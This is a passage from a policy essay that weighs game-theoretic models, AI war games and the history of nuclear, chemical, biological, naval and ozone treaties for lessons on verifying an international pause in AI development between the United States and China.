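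A lower risk doesn't help the deal either. When Gan cuts the scenario's basic risk from 75% to 25%, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the states gain so little from pausing that the deal can hold only until month 0.1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines whether self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If any race carried that risk and a joint pause carried none, Gan's payoffs would require a window of 12.4 months, slightly more than the 12 available on the first day. His main example therefore depends on governments fearing a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would refuse to restart if another government cheated.

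It is also unclear what the follower would gain from a successful breakout. Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen position. But in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still builds the final system first, in month 39.6, because it does its own research much faster. The breakout is therefore worth 3.2 points only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it lets the follower coerce the leader before either finishes.

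Gan derives how long the leader would have to answer a breakout by the follower, but assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to answer one by the leader. If the follower's window also shrinks as compute grows, the pause ends at month 12.4.

He also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms or expose their hosts' secrets, the danger Coe and Vaynman identified. The model treats each review as a separate game, but two governments that can calculate when the deal will end have a reason to cheat before then. Gan points out that repeated renewal could also make cooperation easier, since each side would have more future benefits to lose.

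Even with enough monitoring to deter cheating, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by pausing alone. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so the outcome again depends on trust. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country does equally well by complying or cheating if its rival complies, so the slightest doubt about the rival favours cheating. At the highest level that the countries would accept at the outset, Gan's payoffs imply that a government should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 36% likely to do so. But monitoring at that level uses up everything the countries would gain from the pause.

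### What rivals know, and what they are racing for

Better information about a rival's compliance helps in Gan's model, but information about its capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a powerful military technology. Each state can gain speed by giving up safety, and a disaster would affect them all. The race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. When states in the model learn each other's capabilities, rivals that turn out to be far apart compete less, while rivals that turn out to be close have more reason to cut corners on safety.

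Close rivals also have the shortest response window in Gan's model. An inspection that reveals how good B's models are could therefore make a pause harder to keep, even if it proves that B has complied. This is another reason to prefer yes-or-no checks.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that could hold without outside enforcement. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would give up a good chance of winning, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries. The leader also needs something valuable to share that won't help the laggard build the forbidden technology, and in general AI research it would be hard to tell which discoveries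 meet that condition.

In simpler models, the outcome depends mostly on what governments believe they would gain by winning the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal pace and at a faster pace that neglects safety. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Both countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries see the same risks and benefits, so it doesn't cover disagreement between Washington and Beijing about how dangerous AGI is.

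Besides pausing or racing, countries can sabotage each other's AI projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. If Root is right about the incentives, a pause agreement would also have to cover attacks on data centres and laboratories. Otherwise, a country whose data centre fails by accident during a pause may suspect its rival and retaliate.

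According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company would stop AI development if and only if its rivals did. If companies can't reliably observe whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. As a result, they may all continue for longer than any of them would like.

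### What happens when people play

People in a role-played game can misjudge a rival, run out of time or change their minds, whereas a formal model fixes in advance what each side wants. Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running games about AI races, began as a free-form exercise in 2018. Its players represent governments, including China's, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform the world. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) draws lessons from the first 30 events, and facilitators were still running the game in 2024.

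The designers wanted to explore plausible futures, identify critical decisions and teach participants, and they were still changing the game after those 30 events. Even a careful count of the agreements players reached would therefore combine results from games with different rules and players, and it would be a poor estimate of how often real governments would agree.

The American research organisation RAND has run more exercises, but of a narrower kind. RAND's Girven reports 52 runs of nine AGI crisis scenarios in one year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, which implies about 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations in total. In the Day After exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. No team plays China, so the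 players can recommend a deal but can't conclude one.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

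Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up the American one. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. The summary by Predd and colleagues doesn't give the number of players on each side, but it says the split depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

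The same players also had to judge whether the technical claims from China and from the American company were true. This is the information problem from the formal models, but in the game it arises before anyone has made an offer. A government that can't tell whether its own leading company has built AGI will struggle to decide what to ask of a rival, let alone how to check that the rival has complied.

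The scenario may have influenced the recommendations. It opens with a Chinese crash programme and a 12-month deadline, so players begin with a race already under way and little time to negotiate. A scenario that opened with a serious accident in both countries might have produced more support for an entente. The players also know that nobody will lose an election, a company or a war because of their recommendations.

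Controlled experiments give up some of this realism to isolate a cause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports one such experiment, and its title states the main finding. If governments react the same way, the side that believes it is losing is most likely to abandon a pause, even if both sides have complied so far. But neither such an experiment nor a two-hour game can reproduce the second year of a pause, when officials have changed, chips have accumulated and the response window is half as long as it was at signing.

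## The record of nuclear inspection and arms limits

Countries have tried to limit and inspect one another's nuclear programmes since 1946, a record that includes changes of government, wars and deliberate cheating.

### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on how the world might control them. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal did most of the committee's work. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives their conclusions. A reactor built for power also makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and guess what each operator intended. The consultants thought this was hopeless. They also expected a ban that relied on inspection to encourage cheating, because each country would fear that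 the others were already cheating.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to change what counted as a violation. An international authority would own all uranium ore and run every dangerous plant. A mine opened by anyone else would itself be a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for.

The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among the major powers, since no UN guard could defend a plant against the country it stood in. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, so the others would have about that long to respond.

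Some of the technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding something that would make it unusable in bombs but still usable for power. According to a 1972 congressional study available on GovInfo, nobody had shown by then that this worked, and prospectors had found uranium in places where nobody expected it in 1946.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Mining executives lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and he retreated to a vaguer "dominion" over ore that left room for licensed private mines. He also added penalties for violations. In his speech of June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He concluded that no permanent member of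 the Security Council should be able to veto the penalties. The Acheson and Lilienthal groups both opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable. The United States had insisted on a veto when it helped write the UN Charter, because it wouldn't let others order its troops into action.

The two sides also disagreed about who would give up what first. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control was working, but he gave no date. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the ban to come before the control system. His draft treaty required countries to destroy their bombs within three months, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the National Library of New Zealand.

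Whether American disarmament or international inspection came first, one side would be in danger. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to balance the large Soviet army. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors to look for uranium, the first task of the proposed international authority, while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but its proposals barely covered undeclared ones.

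In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Americans had estimated that the Soviet Union would need 5 to 25 years to build a bomb, and it tested one in 1949.

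A better offer might have failed too. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. But the Americans did little to find out. The study on GovInfo describes a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let inspectors make some decisions by majority vote. The amendment could have moved the argument from the veto to the inspectors' powers, a less sensitive subject, but the Americans never explored it.

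### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

Governments eventually settled for the system the consultants had rejected, in which countries keep their own plants and admit inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards on all their nuclear material. For the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, safeguards apply only to what they volunteer.

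A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors check the designs, then audit the material at each plant. They take the opening stock, add deliveries, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the amount they find by weighing and sampling at the end of the period. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material, which the agency calls maintaining "continuity of knowledge".

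Two numbers set the standard for nuclear inspections. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect that this amount is missing, and it roughly matches the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
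| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The method works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, their margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such a plant, inspectors have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence.

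The worst failure was in Iraq and had nothing to do with measurement. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites and in other buildings at the same centre. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb by the following spring, between two inspections, but the Gulf War stopped it. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's secret work only after its defeat, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

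The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to accept. States that accept it report on mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, as well as on nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit a place on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. The protocol made it harder to hide a programme like Iraq's, but a state that plans to hide one can decline to sign.

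### North Korea was caught early

North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation early does not guarantee compliance. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed two sites where it seemed to be hiding waste from this work, and in February 1993 the agency demanded to see them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the required three months' notice ran out.

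In 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had already made. The United States considered bombing the reactor but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its plutonium plants while inspectors monitored them, and the United States promised fuel oil and help with two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

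The freeze held for eight years at the sites it covered. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day of notice because it had served the rest in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

Inspectors had reported the problem 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Other governments had time to respond, but they found no option they were willing to carry out, because a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit terms also favoured cheats, since a member could leave on three months' notice and keep everything it had built while it belonged.

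Most members of the treaty have never given inspectors similar cause for alarm. That is a success, but it partly reflects the selection effect that Downs and colleagues described, because most of those states never wanted a bomb.

### The Iran deal and its one-year warning

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) was designed around how long other countries would have to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. American officials estimated that Iran could at the time make enough enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and they wanted to lengthen this breakout time to about a year.

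Making one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which would need 14 months at about 0.9 units per machine per year. Iran could also keep about 200 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, and starting from that stock would save two to three months. The two limits together gave a breakout time, the time needed to produce one significant quantity, of about 12 months.

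The negotiators then set deadlines so that the response to a suspected violation would take less than the year Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the dispute could last at most 24 days. A formal complaint could bring back UN sanctions in about 65 days. Even if one procedure followed the other, sanctions would return after about three months, leaving about nine months before Iran could have the material.

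The procedure for restoring sanctions, known as snapback, also avoided the veto problem that had defeated Baruch's plan. After a complaint, the sanctions returned within 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran, but the United States, Britain or France could use theirs to restore the sanctions.

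Critics had two serious objections. First, the limit on centrifuges lasted only 10 years and the limits on enrichment and uranium stocks lasted 15, after which Iran could lawfully build an industry with a breakout time of weeks. Second, the breakout calculation covered only declared plants, so a secret one would shorten the warning. To guard against this, the deal had inspectors follow uranium from the mine and monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts.

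The United States was the first party to leave the Iran nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The deal had elaborate procedures for responding to Iranian cheating, but if the United States left, Iran's only remedy was to stop complying. Iran waited a year, then exceeded the limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

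Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 60 separative work units for one bomb, roughly 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. The 5,060 centrifuges that the deal allowed could do it in about five days if Iran set them up for the purpose.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September, Iran agreed to let inspectors back into undamaged facilities. But Britain, France and Germany had already started the snapback procedure, which was due to expire in October, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* lists the three countries' reasons: Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its stock of 60% uranium. The procedure worked as designed,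 since Russia and China objected but could not block it. Iran then stopped carrying out the September agreement, so restoring sanctions also led to inspectors losing access.

In November 2026, inspectors still could not see Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's last estimate, for June 2025, was 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors can't verify the location or condition of this uranium and have also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Before June 2025, they had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. A second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September and that inspectors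 had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant.

Inspectors have never visited the enrichment facility that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, when the bombing began, and they still don't know exactly where it is (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. A failure to verify is not evidence of diversion, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing the bombed plants.

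Iran's refusal fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why a threatened state limits inspection. Iranian officials accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. They also complained that a $20 million American reward for information about the nuclear programme might tempt inspectors to spy. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruling out access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met. A government with something to hide would find these arguments convenient, but an innocent one could also make them.

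### Counting warheads under New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Twice a year, each side gave the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with an identification number for each, and it reported movements between lists. Each side could check much of this by satellite, because missile silos and submarines are hard to hide.

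Satellites can't detect how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival, inspectors received a list of the warheads on each missile there. They chose one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers that concealed their design. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten inspections would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them.

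The treaty also simplified its count by treating each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Experts can therefore estimate that each country has about 1,700 deployed warheads without accusing either of breaking the 1,550 limit.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the limits (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The United States made the same promise. Relying only on satellites and spies, the State Department judged that Russia had stayed close to the warhead limit in 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The limits thus lasted almost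 six years after inspections stopped and almost three years after the exchange of data ended, probably because neither side had much to gain from a few more warheads.

New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but Trump did not commit himself. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, who called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China is building up its arsenal and refuses to limit it while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each. Experts expect China to have about 1,000 by 2030. Russia replied that Britain and France should be included as well.

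The commitments that followed New START were much weaker than a treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September, after those six months had passed, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, says that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but agreeing on that need does not limit any country's arsenal.

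### What carries over to AI

New START is the closest nuclear precedent for an AI pause between the United States and China, because the IAEA's compulsory safeguards apply only to states without nuclear weapons. The American and Russian arsenals were about the same size, so equal limits required similar concessions from both sides. An AI agreement would lack that advantage, because equal limits would require the leader to give up more, and the follower would find it hard to accept limits that preserved the leader's lead.

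Inspectors should be able to count chips roughly as they counted missiles. There are millions of chips rather than hundreds of missiles, but inspectors could check a random sample. If 1% of the chips on a declared list were missing, checking 300 entries chosen at random would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time, whether the list had 100,000 entries or ten million. The check would not detect chips that a government had left off the list, as Iraq left its enrichment plants out of its declarations.

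Material accounting is harder to adapt. Diverted uranium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but a chip that runs a forbidden job overnight can be back on permitted jobs by morning. Inspectors would therefore have to account for every hour of a chip's use as well as its location. Small errors would matter, as they do in a plutonium plant. The United States has computing power equal to very roughly 12 million H100s. If inspectors could account for 99% of its use, the other 1% would still be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months, provided engineers could make the scattered chips work together.

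Physics also determines the significant quantity, so eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 2040 as now. A threshold in FLOP, by contrast, has to fall as algorithms improve, and the parties could dispute each revision.

The greatest difference between nuclear material and AI models is probably that models can be copied. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided the American nuclear monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. It said that sharing the theory might save a rival only a year or so, because the rival would still need many years to build the plants. A file of model weights provides more than theory, because it contains the finished system. A state that deletes its models may still have a copy, whereas one that ships out its enriched uranium has to start enriching again if it changes its mind.

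The consultants' red light could partly solve the problem of machines with both civilian and forbidden uses. A treaty could make owning a large undeclared data centre a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what it had computed. The 1946 plan went further and would have given the dangerous plants to an international authority. There was hardly any civilian nuclear industry to take over at the time, yet mining companies still helped to weaken the plan. Five American companies now own most of the world's AI compute, and they have far more to lose than the mining companies did.

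Private ownership alone doesn't prevent inspection. The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors in Japan and elsewhere, and each country's government answers to the agency for what inspectors find. The bigger problem for AI is that companies have most of the expertise, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs and employed the people who understood them. A government may therefore need a company's help to judge whether that company has broken the rules.

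An AI treaty could improve on the exit terms that North Korea used. If members could leave on three months' notice and keep every chip they had bought, a government might comply for years, build up its stock and leave when its lead was most useful. A freeze on new chips would prevent this. So would requiring a departing member to give up the chips it acquired under the treaty, but that rule would depend on the other members' ability to collect them.

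## The record of biological, chemical, naval and ozone treaties

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and every nuclear bomb needs one or the other. Governments also have treaties on germs, gases, warships and refrigerants. Some of these are much harder to track, and others are easy to replace with something the treaty doesn't cover.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

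The Soviet Union belonged to the convention from the start and violated it until the country dissolved in December 1991, more than 16 years later. Russia inherited the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak, in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, while other estimates go up to 65,000. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines.

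The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk. The United States concluded that the anthrax had escaped from a weapons plant. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in the first half of 1992, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected that autumn.

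The United States had more success with a violation that satellites could see. In 1983 they spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defence. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the American message to Moscow that no new agreement on strategic arms would be possible until the violation was corrected. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and took the radar down. The Americans had no comparable evidence about the germ laboratories.

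Historians still don't know why the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons or whom it meant to use them against, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history. Alibek later said he had believed the United States had a secret program too, until he toured abandoned American facilities in 1991. If his superiors also believed this, some openness might have helped, as in an assurance game. But this is one defector's account, and Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

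Negotiators worked on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. American officials argued that the inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the State Department still reports concerns about Russia's compliance.

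A ban on a line of AI research, such as work on self-improving systems, would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention than like a limit on chips, because small teams could do the work on ordinary machines and describe it as something else. Governments would then depend heavily on insiders to reveal violations, so an agreement could protect people who report them and let inspectors interview staff in private. These measures would benefit a closed country more than an open one, because violations would be harder to hide where researchers can change employers, travel and talk to reporters. The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of employees quiet about its biological weapons program for well over a decade.

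### Chemical inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and relevant factories. Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and routinely visit chemical plants. By July 2023, they had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023). The United States finished last, 11 years after its final deadline. The delay caused little alarm, probably because inspectors could see that the remaining weapons were still in storage.

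The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared weapons. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused government may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

By July 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for less confrontational missions, often to investigate an attack on their own soil. The most recent dispute has so far followed the same pattern. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the frog toxin epibatidine.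 In March, they asked Russia for clarification under the convention, which is a step short of a challenge inspection.

A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned of the violation, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the violator can claim to have been cleared. The host has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, while a data centre operator could stop a forbidden job and erase its logs in minutes.

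An unused right of inspection may still deter some cheating, but it did not deter Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American airstrikes, after sarin attacks near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by some counts. It declared weapons at 26 locations, and the chemicals it handed over were destroyed abroad. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration but could not prove what was missing. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before, but a government fighting a civil war for its survival had little reason to care about its vote.

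The inspectors made progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and handed over documents, and in May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. AP (2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's vote in July and that the OPCW suspects about 100 sites beyond the original 26. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in November inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

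Cooperation doesn't guarantee that evidence survives. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a visit to a military base near Aleppo, where inspectors expected to examine 75 suspicious cylinders. They had told the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but when they arrived in January 2026, they learned that someone had taken the cylinders to a scrapyard a month earlier.

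An AI inspectorate could avoid part of this problem by choosing sites for short-notice visits at random. No government would then have to accuse another to get an inspection, and a visit would not imply guilt. Inspecting undeclared data centres would still require a tip and someone willing to act on it. The OPCW's staff have no authority to open an investigation of an undeclared site on their own initiative.

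### Battleships and the ships that took their place

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, so no power could secretly add many to its fleet. The treaty stopped most new battleship building for ten years and capped the total tonnage each power could eventually keep.

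| Power | Ratio | Battleships and battlecruisers, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan had wanted a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%. The bargain wasn't as bad for Japan as the ratio suggests. The United States had two oceans to defend, and it promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam. Without limits, it could also have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three.

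The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches, but it put no limit on the number of cruisers. The powers soon competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, largely because Britain and the United States disagreed about which cruisers to limit. In 1930, the two countries and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but left out most ships of 600 tons or less. Japan then built torpedo boats that were officially just under 600 tons but were armed almost as heavily as destroyers. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934 because it was top-heavy.

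A cap on the FLOP in any single training run has the same weakness as the cruiser rule, since a developer could do many runs just below the limit. The developer could also let existing models work longer on each problem. A cap on total compute would be closer to the limits on battleship tonnage and much harder to get around, but it could still cover the wrong thing. The negotiators of 1922 cared much less about the carriers and aircraft that decided the Pacific war than about battleships.

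Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and was free of its limits at the end of 1936. By then it had occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and officers who resented the ratio had gained control of its navy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile political aims determine how America's rivals arm, whatever agreements they sign. Japan's exit fits that view, but the battleship limits had largely held for 14 years, which is hard to explain if agreements make no difference.

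The treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other powers learned of Japan's decision well before it could lawfully lay down a larger battleship, which would then take years more to finish. Two years would be an even longer warning in AI, provided the departing country kept to the limits in the meantime. However, in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens that hid the shipyard. Foreign navies knew a battleship was coming but learned its true size only after the war. Counting chips could leave a similar gap, because it wouldn't show how good the models are.

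A ratio like the one in the naval treaties might suit AI because it doesn't require equal forces. But if the United States and China froze their present shares of the world's compute, the ratio would be 5 to 0.7, since the United States has 72% and China about 10%. That is much less equal than the 5 to 3 naval ratio that Japanese officers found humiliating.

### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

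The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. A country that stayed out could have kept using cheap CFCs while members paid to protect the ozone layer, and perhaps taken customers from members' factories. The protocol therefore barred members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them. It also restricted trade in products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators.

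The effect of these trade measures depends on how many other countries have joined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would lose 20 points by switching to substitutes and 40 by being shut out of the whole world market. If members make up a share s of that market, a country that stays out loses 40s, so it does better by joining when s is above one half. The protocol could take effect only once its members accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled gases. In this example, every other country would then have a reason to join.

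Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990, the members also set up a fund to pay these countries' additional costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. If a fund covers 15 of the 20 points in the example, a country gains by joining once members make up an eighth of the market. Every UN member now belongs to the treaty. When Russia couldn't meet its deadline in the 1990s, the other members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its CFC factories.

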